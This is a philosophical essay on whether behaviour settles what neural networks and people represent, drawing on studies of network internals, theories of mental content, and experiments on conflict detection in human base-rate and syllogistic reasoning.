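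For two angles *A* and *B* on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)|. This distance is 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. A midpoint at the centre has no direction, so the method fails for those numbers. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each.

Networks of both kinds can give the correct answer every time. Their logits differ more, because the Pizza method tends to give a smaller margin when the midpoints are close to the centre. The networks therefore behave identically only under the narrower definitions of behaviour.

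Networks that each draw a single picture are a closer match. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that take the coordinates of a point and output its colour. Some had evolved over many generations as visitors to a website chose the pictures they liked. The researchers then trained other networks, by the standard method, to reproduce the same pictures. Because there are so few possible inputs, the picture shows everything the network does.

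The two kinds of network were very different inside. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth, while similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the image. The researchers call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it handles one feature in several disconnected places, and "entangled" because it mixes unrelated features together. They suspect that large models have the same flaw and that it limits what they can learn, but their evidence comes from very small networks. If they are right about learning, networks like these would also differ at the fourth grade of behavioural evidence, which includes the effects of further training.

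In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Alex Grzankowski argues that whether a system is intelligent or understands anything depends partly on how it carries out a process. He criticises a study in which Microsoft researchers judged the language model GPT-4 by its performance on a wide range of tasks. He recommends examining a model's weights and activations to learn what it represents and which algorithms it runs. Like Block, he does not claim to know exactly what intelligence requires.

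The addition networks support part of his case, since correct answers alone do not show which algorithm produced them. But the networks give no reason to think that one understands addition better than the other. Inferring a difference in understanding from a difference in process requires an account of which processes count as understanding, and neither Grzankowski nor Block has a complete one.

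### Belief as a relation to a stored representation

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that to believe something is to stand in a particular relation to a mental representation with a sentence-like structure. Psychological laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine that relation. They argue mainly that such representations explain findings that a list of dispositions can only describe.

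People are quicker and more accurate at picking the clubs and spades out of a pack of cards than at picking the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions describe the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that the second instruction leaves people with a representation containing two negations, which they have to translate whenever they see a spade. A dispositionalist can add slow sorting to the dispositions associated with the second belief, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where that disposition comes from.

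They also cite an experiment in which people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a 3 too briefly to notice it. This made them respond faster to an 8, but a brief 8 did not speed up their response to a 3. The asymmetry suggests that their minds had applied a rule of inference to the sentence's form.

Another of their examples is a 1959 experiment in which people did a dull task and then accepted either $1 or $20 to tell others it was fun. Those who had accepted $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who had accepted $20. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that lying for so little conflicted with these people's belief that they were good, and that they escaped the resulting discomfort by coming to believe the task really was fun.

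This approach also offers an answer to Schwitzgebel's question about which beliefs about the planets are stored. Other things being equal, people should take longer to judge a claim they have to work out than one they have stored. Response times, which experiments on conflict in human reasoning also use, can therefore help distinguish stored beliefs from those worked out when needed.

Schwitzgebel replies that this describes only the architecture of human minds. An alien could believe that plaid dungarees are hideous even if it never changed its opinions to feel better about a lie, and even if it sorted cards equally fast under either instruction. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would answer that the nature of belief is whatever the best scientific explanations of it require.

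His reply is persuasive against the claim that every possible believer must have sentence-like representations. It is weaker as a reason to ignore such representations in humans, if they do explain people's dispositions. However, every finding that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite is a difference in behaviour, even if only in speed. The findings are evidence that behaviour has a structured inner cause, but none of them involves two people who would always behave alike and yet believe different things.

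The dispute therefore does not settle what language models are like. Researchers would need to find out how a model stores and changes its information, without assuming that the laws of human psychology apply to it.

### What makes a state about one thing rather than another?

Even if inner states have contents of their own, something has to determine what those contents are. Machine-learning researchers usually don't need to specify what does. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that these researchers use "representation" for any internal encoding of data that a model can use. This is a good working definition for engineers, but it doesn't specify what an encoding is about or when it would be mistaken. Philosophers have tried to answer those questions by appealing to information, causes, structure and function.

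On an informational theory, a state represents what it carries information about, as the rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age. The two shop programs could therefore differ in content even though they give the same answers, because only one has a bit that tracks Sunday opening exactly. Researchers use probes to look for such correlations in language models.

Correlations are very easy to find, so they can mislead researchers. Suppose 90 shops in 100 open on Saturday. For those 90, the bit for "same on both days" is 1 exactly when the shop opens on Sunday. A researcher who mistook it for a record of Sunday opening would be right about 90 per cent of the shops, and might never suspect that the program used the bit for anything else.

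According to a simple causal theory, a brain state represents dogs if dogs cause it. But a dog causes the state through reflected light and an image on the retina, and it is unclear why the state should represent the dog rather than the light or the image. A horse in poor light may cause the same state. If the content includes everything that can cause the state, the state means "dog, or horse in poor light" and is never mistaken. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. His solution was that horses cause the state only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause it if horses never did.

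For a language model trained only on text, the causal chain is even longer. Dogs lead people to write about them, that writing becomes training data, and later a user types "dog" into a prompt. A causal theorist has to explain why the resulting activation should be about the animal and not the word, its nearest cause.

Causal theories also allow internally identical systems to represent different things because of their histories. One network could have learned from writers on Earth and another, with identical weights, from writers on Putnam's Twin Earth. They would produce the same activations and sentences, but their states for "water" might be about different liquids.

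On structural theories, inner states represent things the way a map does. A map represents a city because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. On such a theory, the two skull networks might differ in content, because the same picture can come from states with very different relations to one another. Landau and Keren discuss a related claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that larger and more capable models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Researchers measure how similar one model's activations are for each pair of inputs, then check whether another model's activations are similar for the same pairs. Larger and more capable models tend to agree more on which pairs are similar.

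Landau and Keren object that a match in structure does not determine what any particular state is about. Twelve points in a circle could equally stand for months, hours or the notes of the chromatic scale. They also cite a mathematical result from 2026 that larger models have more opportunities for chance correlations. In the same work, correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement, though some more local similarities remained. A structural theory of what language models represent would therefore need to exclude accidental matches and explain why a genuine match is with one subject rather than another.

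According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs, and it has that function because earlier states of that kind did so successfully. If a horse triggers the state in poor light, that is an error, because responding to horses is not the state's function. These theories therefore have a natural answer to the disjunction problem, but they make content depend on history.

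Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of a person. This Swampman would behave just like the original, but on classical versions of teleosemantics its states would represent nothing, because they would have no history of success. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's more flexible version, on which Swampman's states would begin to acquire content once it learned from its surroundings. On this version, learning and design can provide functions, not only evolution, so the theory could apply to language models.

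It is harder to say which functions training provides. Friedl and colleagues' two weather systems, for example, receive identical rewards, so the rewards would not show whether a state's job is to track sunshine or the evaluators' opinion. Landau and Keren, following Shea, think that content also depends on how later parts of the system use a state, and they recommend tracing those uses inside the network. This could distinguish the two weather systems before their answers diverged, but it would not help with Swampman, whose parts all work exactly as the original's do. If history helps to fix content, then even a complete reading of a language model's activations would also leave the model's content partly open.

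## What do experiments on conflict detection in human reasoning show?

Two people can give the same wrong answer to a puzzle even though only one of them senses that something is wrong with their answer. Since the late 2000s, the psychologist Wim De Neys and others have looked for signs of this difference in what people say while they think, how long they take, how confident they feel, and how their brains and skin react.

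### One problem in two versions

*Biased but in Doubt* (De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman, 2011) gives a typical problem. A psychologist has written descriptions of 995 women and 5 men, and picks one at random. The description says Jo is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to go out cruising with friends on Friday nights, listening to loud music and drinking beer. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman? Most people say a man, because the description fits a stereotype, but the base rates (the sizes of the two groups) favour a woman.

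Suppose the description is ten times as common among men as among women. The 5 men then count as much as 50 women, so the odds that Jo is a man are 50 to 995, a probability of about 5 per cent. "A man" would be the better answer only if the description were more than 199 times as common among men. Some descriptions are so informative that the group sizes hardly matter, such as Jo having given birth to two children. De Neys and colleagues therefore used only descriptions that people in a pilot study had judged moderately informative.

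The control version keeps the description but swaps the numbers, so that there are 995 men and 5 women, and the stereotype and the base rates both favour a man. Researchers call the first version a conflict problem and the control a no-conflict problem. Half the participants see a given description in one version and half see it in the other, so differences in difficulty between descriptions cannot explain a difference between the versions.

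Most people answer "a man" both times. The lax detection hypothesis is that they never notice that the group sizes in the conflict version favour the other answer. The flawless detection hypothesis is that they notice but fail to resist the intuitive answer. If they notice, the conflict version should affect them in some way even when they give the stereotypical answer; otherwise they should treat the two versions alike. The most informative comparison is therefore between wrong answers to conflict problems and right answers to control problems.

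De Neys (2010) called conflict detection "remarkably flawless" in *Feeling We're Wrong*, an abstract for a conference talk. But an average difference between the versions would show only that some people notice the conflict, not that everyone does.

### Thinking aloud

In an experiment that De Neys and Glumicic published in 2008, participants thought aloud while solving problems like Jo's. Someone who noticed the conflict might have said that Jo was probably a man, although the sample had more women. De Neys and colleagues report that, as lax detection predicts, hardly anyone mentioned the group sizes except the few who gave the base-rate answer.

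*The Effortless Nature of Conflict Detection During Thinking* (Franssens and De Neys, 2009) reports that De Neys and Glumicic nevertheless argued that people have little difficulty detecting such conflicts. Part of their evidence was that participants took longer on conflict problems than on control problems, even when they gave the stereotypical answer. On this account, people sense that something is wrong but cannot put it into words.

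A later experiment tested people's memory straight after each problem by asking them to decide whether a string of letters was a word. They were slower to recognise words associated with the stereotype after a conflict problem than after a control problem. The effect was smaller, but still significant, when they had given the stereotypical answer. De Neys and colleagues take this as a sign that these participants had tried to suppress the stereotype. If they had merely considered the base rates and found them unconvincing, it would be harder to explain why the related words became less accessible.

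### Brain activity

The anterior cingulate cortex is a region on the inner surface of the brain's frontal lobes. Psychologists associate it with conflict partly because of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. The task is harder when the word "red" appears in blue ink. *Anterior cingulate conflict monitoring and adjustments in control* (2004) reports that conflict-related activity in this region during the task predicted greater activity in the prefrontal cortex and later adjustments in behaviour.

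De Neys, Vartanian and Goel (2008), in *Smarter Than We Think*, looked for the same kind of activity in people solving the "lawyer-engineer" problem. As in Jo's problem, the description might sound like an engineer, for example, when nearly everyone in the sample is a lawyer. The researchers monitored the anterior cingulate and the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area psychologists associate with holding back a response. The prefrontal area was active specifically when people avoided the stereotypical answer, while the cingulate was active even when they gave it.

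According to De Neys and colleagues, the cingulate was much more active during conflict problems than during control problems, and the increase was as clear for wrong answers as for right ones. This pattern is what we would expect if detection were flawless, with everyone registering the conflict and only some people overcoming it. But the participants solved almost 100 problems in the scanner, and that much repetition might have taught them to watch for a mismatch that they would have missed in a single problem.

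That experiment used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow over several seconds and is therefore a poor guide to when people register the conflict. Electrodes on the scalp are much faster. *Fast and slow thinking* (2018) reports that conflict problems increased two waves of electrical activity, the N2 and the P3, which typically appear within half a second of a stimulus. It concludes that people can process base rates quickly, without deliberate thought.

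Recordings of hand movements give less support to the idea that people register base rates early. In one experiment, people moved a mouse cursor towards one of two answers to a base-rate problem under time pressure. The descriptions influenced their early movements and interfered with their use of the base rates, while the base rates interfered with their use of the descriptions only rarely and later. If everyone does register the base rates early, this has little effect on where they first move the cursor.

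### Skin conductance

When people become aroused, they sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. De Neys's group used this to study a different kind of conflict, between whether a conclusion is believable and whether it follows logically. Take the argument "All birds have wings. Crows have wings. Therefore, crows are birds." The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because things that aren't birds can also have wings. In a control argument such as "All birds have wings. Crows are birds. Therefore, crows have wings", belief and logic agree.

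Thirty students at the University of Leuven, none of whom had taken a logic course, judged whether the conclusions of eight such arguments followed logically. They answered 52 per cent of the conflict problems correctly and 89 per cent of the others. Electrodes on the palm recorded how much their skin conductance changed between the appearance of the conclusion and their answer. It changed more during conflict problems. The difference was not significant while they read the opening sentence or after they answered.

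The students also took about 0.7 seconds longer on conflict problems, which might have given their skin more time to react. But the difference remained when the researchers counted only the first three seconds after the conclusion appeared. It also appeared between each student's first conflict problem and first control problem, so practice does not explain it.

In a second experiment, another 30 students saw the same arguments but judged only whether the last sentence was believable. Logic was no longer relevant, and the difference in skin conductance disappeared. The averages, in microsiemens (a unit of conductance), were as follows:

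| Conclusion | Do belief and logic conflict? | Judging logic | Judging believability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable, follows | No | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Believable, does not follow | Yes | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Unbelievable, follows | Yes | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Unbelievable, does not follow | No | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The control experiment is good evidence that the effect depends on the task and not just on the sentences. However, the effect appeared only with believable conclusions. With unbelievable ones, the students' skin response was the same whether or not there was a conflict. The researchers suggested that an unbelievable statement is arousing in itself, which masks any further response. That may be right, but half of the conflict problems still provided no evidence of detection.

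Response times followed a different pattern from skin conductance. Students who judged only believability still took about 0.65 seconds longer on the conflict problems, almost as large a delay as in the first experiment. Other researchers have also found that people judge believability more slowly, and make more mistakes, when it conflicts with logical validity. Either people register logical structure without being asked, or something else about these arguments slows them down. Either way, response times and skin conductance cannot be measuring exactly the same thing.

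De Neys's group concluded that even the most biased reasoners detected the conflict. The increase in skin conductance was not reliably correlated with how many conflict problems a student solved (the correlation was 0.15). The increase also did not differ significantly between the six students who had solved no conflict problems and the seven who had solved all of them, though with so few people, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The researchers called for caution until others had replicated the finding.

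### Confidence

A brain region or sweat gland might react to conflict without affecting what the person thinks. De Neys and colleagues raised this possibility about their own earlier results. They reasoned that if the signal makes people aware that their answer is questionable, it should lower their confidence in it.

In the first experiment, 247 students solved three conflict problems and three control problems of the Jo type. After each one, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. They gave the base-rate answer to only 20 per cent of the conflict problems, and answered 95 per cent of the control problems correctly. Their confidence was about 10 points lower after conflict problems than after control problems, and the drop was the same size when the researchers counted only the conflict problems that students got wrong.

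To rule out learning, the researchers also analysed only the first problem each student saw. Students who gave the stereotypical answer to a conflict problem were significantly less confident than those who began with a control problem. Those who gave the correct, base-rate answer were about as confident as the control group. This makes it less likely that conflict problems lower everyone's confidence by being more complicated, although few students answered correctly.

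The second experiment used the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Participants read that Bill is punctual, unimaginative and good at mathematics. They then chose the more likely of two statements, that he plays in a rock band or that he is an accountant and plays in a rock band. The second cannot be more likely, because whenever it is true, the first is true too. In the control version, the first statement was instead that Bill is an accountant, which is both the intuitive answer and the correct one.

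Each of 147 students solved one problem of each kind. They answered 24 per cent of the conflict problems and 96 per cent of the control problems correctly, and their confidence was again about 10 points lower after the conflict problems. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. When the researchers looked only at the first problem each student saw, the difference in confidence fell just short of statistical significance. The two versions also lead people to choose different statements, and people might have been less sure of "accountant and rock musician" than of "accountant" only because it fits the description of Bill less well.

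The third experiment compared 109 adolescents with an average age of 13 and 126 with an average age of 16. Earlier research had found that the ability to monitor conflict is still developing at these ages, so De Neys and colleagues predicted a smaller drop in confidence in the younger group. Both groups got most conflict problems wrong, but confidence fell by 4 points in the younger group and by 10 in the older one. On the first base-rate problem, the 13-year-olds who answered wrongly were 83 per cent confident on average, compared with 82 per cent for those given a control problem. The figures for the 16-year-olds were 67 and 82 per cent.

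The two groups therefore gave similar answers but differed in how much they doubted them. De Neys and colleagues say they do not know why. The younger adolescents may have been worse at monitoring their own thinking, or they may have known less about probability, so the stereotype conflicted with less of what they knew. Or their brains may have registered the conflict without this affecting their confidence.

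### Less extreme numbers

A ratio of 995 to 5 is hard to overlook, so the early experiments may have made detection unusually easy. Pennycook and colleagues tested this in 2012 and found that the difference in response time disappeared when the groups were 70 and 30. Two later experiments with similar ratios found signs of detection, one in response times and the other in confidence. But both presented the description before the group sizes, which may have made the sizes more noticeable.

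Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, tried to settle the question with 63 students at Jiangxi Normal University in China. The students first saw the group sizes, which were close to 700 and 300, 70 and 30, or 7 and 3, and then read a description. Each description was very short, such as "Person 'A' is creative", to reduce the effect of differences in reading speed. The students gave the base-rate answer to 10 per cent of the conflict problems and 98 per cent of the control problems.

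When students gave the stereotypical answer to a conflict problem, they were slower to answer, less confident, and slower to decide how confident they were. The effects did not depend significantly on whether the numbers were in the hundreds, the tens or single figures. Students who showed a large effect on one measure also tended to show a large effect on the others, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.60.

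The table compares these results with the confidence experiments on adults. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of individuals' differences, calculated from the published test statistics. An effect size of 0.5 means the average difference is half as large as the typical spread around it. All the figures compare wrong (or stereotypical) answers to conflict problems with answers to control problems.

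| Measure | Source | People | Difference on conflict problems | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, base rates of about 995 to 5 | De Neys and colleagues | 231 | About 10 points lower | 0.51 |
| Confidence, conjunction problems | De Neys and colleagues | 107 | About 10 points lower | 0.36 |
| Confidence, base rates of about 7 to 3 | Yang and colleagues | 61 | 9 points lower | 0.81 |
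| Time to answer, base rates of about 7 to 3 | Yang and colleagues | 61 | 1.4 seconds longer | 0.53 |
| Time to rate confidence, base rates of about 7 to 3 | Yang and colleagues | 61 | 0.4 seconds longer | 0.44 |

Confidence fell by about the same number of points in the Chinese experiment as in the others, so its larger effect size does not mean that its participants had more doubts. Each student solved nine problems of each kind, so chance fluctuations could cancel out more than in experiments with one or three.

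This replication is valuable because it comes from a different laboratory and uses three measures at once. But the students saw both kinds of problem many times, so they could have learned to look for conflict. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with one problem per person. Their check that the students understood base rates was also lenient. It used three problems with an uninformative description, such as having dark hair, and they excluded only the one student who got all three wrong. Someone guessing at random would get at least one right seven times out of eight.

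The stereotypical answer is also less clearly a mistake when base rates are moderate. In a group of 700 nurses and 300 writers, a person described as creative is more likely to be a writer if creativity is more than about 2.3 times as common among writers as among nurses. For this reason, Yang and colleagues avoid calling the base-rate answer correct. Their results are good evidence that the group sizes influenced people who seemed to ignore them, but not that those people had noticed an error.

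### Other problems

In the bat-and-ball problem, people have to work out the price of a ball. They learn that buying it with a bat costs $1.10 in total, and that the bat is $1 dearer. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. In the control version, the bat costs $1 rather than $1 more than the ball, so 10 cents is correct. People who answer 10 cents to the original tend to be less confident than people who give the same answer to the control. The problem involves algebra and no stereotypes, so the drop in confidence is not limited to judgements about people.

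Psychologists disagree about how much thought conflict detection requires. Many distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking, which experimenters can largely prevent by setting a tight deadline or giving people something else to keep in mind. Yang and colleagues report that several experiments have found signs of conflict detection even under these conditions. Some researchers have therefore proposed that people have logical intuitions, which compete with stereotypes from the start.

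If so, such intuitions probably cover only simple and familiar principles. Researchers looked for their limits by giving logical arguments of varying difficulty to 91 people online. People took about 10.1 seconds when they wrongly rejected a simple valid argument because its conclusion was unbelievable, compared with 8.3 seconds when they correctly accepted one with a believable conclusion. The delay was similar for a valid form that people found harder.

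Invalid arguments produced no such delay. People who wrongly accepted an argument of the crows-are-birds kind took about 7.5 seconds, and people who correctly rejected one with an unbelievable conclusion took 9.2. A second experiment gave the same overall pattern. The researchers concluded that there was evidence of conflict detection for valid arguments but not for invalid ones. The evidence for valid arguments is also open to doubt, because the slower responses were always to unbelievable conclusions, and people may simply take longer over statements they find hard to believe.

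### How many people notice?

By 2018, De Neys and his colleagues allowed that the reliability of detection might vary from person to person. *Individual differences in conflict detection during reasoning* (2018) calls this "a key open question". Yang and colleagues say that several studies have since found that some biased reasoners show no sign of detection. These reasoners are no slower, or no less confident, on conflict problems than on control problems.

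*The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* reports a similar division. Across two experiments, participants as a whole were slower and less confident when there was a conflict, whichever answer they gave. But they fell into two groups, one more sensitive to conflict than the other, and the groups showed different patterns when the base rates were less extreme. This might help explain why experiments with moderate base rates have disagreed, since a sample with more people from the less sensitive group would show a smaller average effect.

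*The Reflective Mind* reports that scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions that includes the bat-and-ball problem, predicted performance on conflict versions of the lawyer-engineer problem. Final answers alone do not show whether people who do well on the test are better at noticing the conflict or better at resisting the intuitive answer once they have noticed it.

The published averages give only a rough idea of how many people fail to notice the conflict. In the first confidence experiment, the effect size for wrong answers was 0.51. If the differences between individuals followed a bell curve, about 31 per cent of people would not have been less confident after conflict problems. The same calculation for the confidence ratings in the Chinese experiment gives 21 per cent.

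The share of people who failed to notice the conflict could be anywhere from zero to about 60 per cent, so the 31 per cent is not an estimate of it. Each person's average came from at most three ratings for each kind of problem, so chance played a large part. Perhaps everyone noticed, and a third of them happened to give the conflict problems higher ratings anyway. At the other extreme, people who noticed nothing would still have shown a drop about half the time by chance, so the 31 per cent could be only half of those who noticed nothing. Narrowing the range would take many more problems per person, but seeing so many might itself teach people to notice the conflict.

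## Do the human findings show content that behaviour does not reveal?

Suppose that Ana and Ben both read Jo's description, learn that the sample contains 995 women and 5 men, and say that Jo is a man. Ana hesitates and doubts her answer. Ben answers at once and feels sure. If Ana's doubt comes from something that she represents and Ben does not, their shared answer has failed to reveal it. The argument goes as follows:

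1. Ana and Ben give the same biased answer to a conflict problem.
2. Ana shows a conflict reaction and Ben does not.
3. Ana could not react in this way unless she represented the principle that favours the other answer, which here is that a person picked at random is more likely to come from the larger group.
4. Ben does not represent that principle while he answers.
5. Therefore Ana and Ben represent different things, and their answer does not settle what they represent.

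Nobody disputes that many people give the same biased answer. The second premise is less secure than the published averages suggest, because most of the experiments compare people's reactions to conflict problems with their reactions to control problems. If Ana solved both versions, said "a man" both times and doubted only one of her answers, she would presumably have represented something different each time, but that would be no surprise because she would also have read different numbers. The argument needs two people who react differently to the same problem, and there is some evidence that such people exist. Pennycook, for example, concluded from his own base-rate experiments that conflict detection sometimes fails. On his model, people who detect a conflict may either override their first answer or look for reasons to keep it, which would explain how Ana could notice the conflict and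 still agree with Ben.

Ben's lack of a reaction is weak evidence for the fourth premise. He may know that group sizes matter but fail to use this knowledge. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish failing to store a belief from failing to access it. In one case they discuss, a person receives an email saying that a bridge will be closed, drives towards it anyway, and remembers the email only on approaching it. The words "while he answers" allow for such lapses, but the experiments cannot easily rule out that the principle was active in Ben's mind but too weak to produce a measurable reaction.

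The third premise is the most controversial, but we should first ask how much the argument would prove if all its premises were true.

### Confidence is behaviour too

A confidence rating is behaviour, because it is an answer to a question. If Ana says that she is 70 per cent sure and Ben says 95, a listener can tell them apart without measuring their brains. Ana also takes measurably longer to answer. The two would probably accept different bets, and Ana might change her mind more readily if given a hint. The experiments on confidence and response time therefore show that a final answer is too little evidence of what someone represents. Dispositionalists have never claimed that a final answer is enough, since they define belief by a whole pattern of dispositions.

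De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, assumes that people consciously feel the uncertainty that a conflict produces and can report it, although they may not know why they are uncertain. If he is right, this reaction to conflict is part of what Schwitzgebel calls the surface, which includes conscious experience.

Skin conductance reflects sweating, which Ana does not choose to do, but a dispositionalist could still include sweaty palms among the tendencies of someone who holds a belief, just as Ryle included shuddering among those of someone who believes that the ice is thin. Cingulate activity, which Ana knows nothing about, is harder to include because it takes place inside the skull. To show that it is evidence of something behaviour does not reveal, an experiment would have to find people who differed in cingulate activity but were alike in their confidence,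 their speed and everything else they were disposed to say or do.

None of the experiments described so far found such people. The students whose skin conductance rose on conflict problems also took longer to answer them. In *Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning*, Purcell, Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge either whether a conclusion followed logically or whether it was believable. Conflict between logic and belief affected people's gaze and pupil size, but also their accuracy and response times.

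Behaviour is sometimes more sensitive than physiological measures. In the skin-conductance study, the students who judged only believability took longer on conflict problems even though their skin did not react. The confidence experiment comes closer to showing content that behaviour does not reveal, because the 13-year-olds who gave the stereotypical answer to their first problem were as confident as those given a control problem. If their cingulates had reacted anyway, their confidence would not have revealed it. But the experiment did not record brain activity, and even if it had, some other behaviour, such as how long they hesitated, might have shown the same difference.

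Bodily measures are still useful as an independent check. A confidence rating depends partly on how a person uses the scale and what they think the experimenter expects, whereas pupil size is much harder to adjust on purpose. Purcell and colleagues found the effect on pupils and gaze even when people answered in line with their beliefs. It also appeared when people were asked only about believability, which made belief-based answers correct. These findings make it less likely that the drop in confidence is only a reporting habit. They support the claim that biased reasoners react to something, but don't show what they react to.

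### Reasoning backwards from a reaction

The anterior cingulate also becomes more active in the Stroop task, and skin conductance rises with many kinds of arousal. Someone who sees such a reaction in Ana during Jo's problem and concludes that she represents the importance of group sizes is making a reverse inference, reasoning backwards from a bodily or brain response to a particular mental state.

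Bayes' rule shows what this inference requires. Let *C* be the claim that a person represents the principle about group sizes, and let *R* be the conflict reaction. Then:

P(*C* given *R*) = P(*R* given *C*) × P(*C*) / [P(*R* given *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*R* given not-*C*) × P(not-*C*)]

The formula divides the people who react and represent the principle by everyone who reacts. Suppose that 100 people say Jo is a man, that 50 of them represent the principle, and that 80 per cent of those 50 show the reaction. That gives 40 people. The result then depends on how many of the other 50 react for some different reason:

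| Share of the other 50 who react anyway | Total number who react | Chance that someone who reacts represents the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 70 | 57 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 45 | 89 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 41 | 98 per cent |

Before seeing the reaction, an observer would put the chance that a person represents the principle at 50 per cent. If 60 per cent of the people who do not represent it react anyway, seeing the reaction raises that chance only to 57 per cent. If only 10 of the 100 people represented the principle to begin with, 8 of them would react along with 54 of the others, and the chance after seeing the reaction would be 13 per cent.

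These numbers are invented. Researchers hoped to use the reaction to tell who represents the principle, but to find the real numbers they would need an independent way to tell. Control problems and the believability task in the skin-conductance study solve part of this difficulty, but neither shows how often people react to a conflict problem for reasons unrelated to the principle.

### De Neys's case for logical intuitions

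De Neys supports something like the third premise with an argument about how people notice a conflict. On an older view in psychology, intuition supplies the stereotypical answer and only slow, deliberate thought can supply the correct one. A person would then have to deliberate to discover any reason to deliberate. Some psychologists proposed that an easier form of deliberation monitors for conflict, or that a separate third system compares the two answers. De Neys replies that neither proposal solves the problem, because something must still work out the correct answer before anything can compare it with the intuitive one.

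His solution is that intuition can often produce both answers. In *Bias and Conflict* (2012), he had already proposed that people have intuitive knowledge of logic and probability, and that a reasoning problem activates this knowledge automatically. On this view, Ana's knowledge about group sizes suggests "a woman" while the stereotype suggests "a man", and she feels the tension between the two answers.

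Experiments that ask for two answers provide some support. Participants first answer as fast as they can, often while also keeping something in memory, and then take as long as they like over a second answer. Those whose second answer is correct often gave the same answer the first time, so they did not need deliberation to find it. The conflict reactions that researchers have found under time pressure support the same conclusion. De Neys accepts that no deadline can rule out all deliberation. He also cites Travers and colleagues and Mata and colleagues, who did not find the usual sensitivity to conflict.

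He models the resulting uncertainty as *U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|, where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions on a scale from 0 to 1. If uncertainty rises above a threshold, the person begins to deliberate. Suppose Ana and Ben both have an intuition of strength 0.9 for "a man", but Ana's intuition for "a woman" has a strength of 0.5 and Ben's has a strength of 0.1. Ana's uncertainty is then 0.6 and Ben's is 0.2, although they give the same answer.

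The formula also shows why uncertainty is poor evidence of a second intuition. De Neys applies it to people who have only one intuition by setting *I*₂ to 0. A third person, Carl, might have a weak hunch of 0.4 that Jo is a man and no inclination to say "a woman". His uncertainty would be 0.6, the same as Ana's, simply because he found the problem difficult.

De Neys thinks the formula is probably too simple and suggests multiplying the result by both strengths might be better. That would separate the two cases, giving 0.27 for Ana and 0 for Carl. But then a lone hunch would never produce doubt, however weak it was, and De Neys himself says weaker hunches should produce more uncertainty. Observers would therefore need something besides the amount of doubt to tell Ana from Carl.

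### A competing answer is not yet a principle

Even if Ana has a second intuition, it may be no more than an inclination to say "a woman". De Neys claims only that intuition and deliberation can arrive at the same response. An adult asked for 3 × 10 says 30 immediately, while a child who is learning to multiply may add 10 three times. The adult has the answer ready and may not be thinking about addition. In a study of logical reasoning by Bago and De Neys, people who quickly gave a correct answer often struggled to justify it, though most managed to once they had time to think.

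Ana might be drawn to the answer "woman" simply because the problem mentions a large number of women, 995, even if she represents nothing about probability. She would then feel torn between two responses, much as people do in the Stroop task.

Brett Hayes, Rachel Stephens and John Dunn develop a related idea in a commentary published with De Neys's article. They compare reasoning problems to buying a car, where an electric car may be better for the environment but cost more. The buyer gives each cue a weight and gathers evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. They think the same kind of model could explain reasoning problems without a division between intuition and deliberation. Conflicting cues would slow a decision down whether or not the person represents a rule for combining them.

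Ana may still represent something relevant. If her inclination to say "a woman" grew steadily with the proportion of women in the sample, we could reasonably say that she represented that proportion. But the third premise requires her to represent that the number of women makes it more likely that Jo is one, and a conflict reaction could arise even if she represented only that there are far more women.

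### Logic or matching sentences?

Simon Handley and others found that validity interferes with judgements of believability at least as strongly as believability interferes with judgements of validity, which suggested that people work out the logic automatically. The strongest evidence against such logical intuitions comes from later work by the same researchers.

*Logical intuition is not really about logic* (Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues, 2022) later tested a simpler explanation. In these experiments, the premises and conclusion matched in being affirmative or negative when the argument was valid, but not when it was invalid. For example, the premises "If the shape is red, it is large" and "The shape is red" lead to the valid conclusion "It is large", which is affirmative, like both premises. Changing the conclusion to "It is not large" makes the argument invalid, but also removes the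 match. A reader who noticed only the "not" would seem to be sensitive to logic.

To separate the effect of logic from that of matching, researchers can use invalid arguments that keep the match, such as "If the shape is red, it is large. The shape is large. Therefore, it is red." Ghasemi and colleagues found that the supposed effect of logic was just as strong for these arguments as for valid ones. *Illusory intuitions* (Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek, 2023) reports that training in logic made people better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when that was their task, but did not reduce the effect of matching on their judgements of believability. It also reports that when matching favoured one response and logic the other, matching dominated people's intuitive responses while logic dominated their deliberate ones.

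Logical intuitions may depend on meaning as well as form. Mekik, Vivier and Markovits point out in *A "logical intuition" based on semantic associations* that people respond differently to arguments with exactly the same form, depending on what related information they can access. An intuition that tracked only logical form should not vary in this way.

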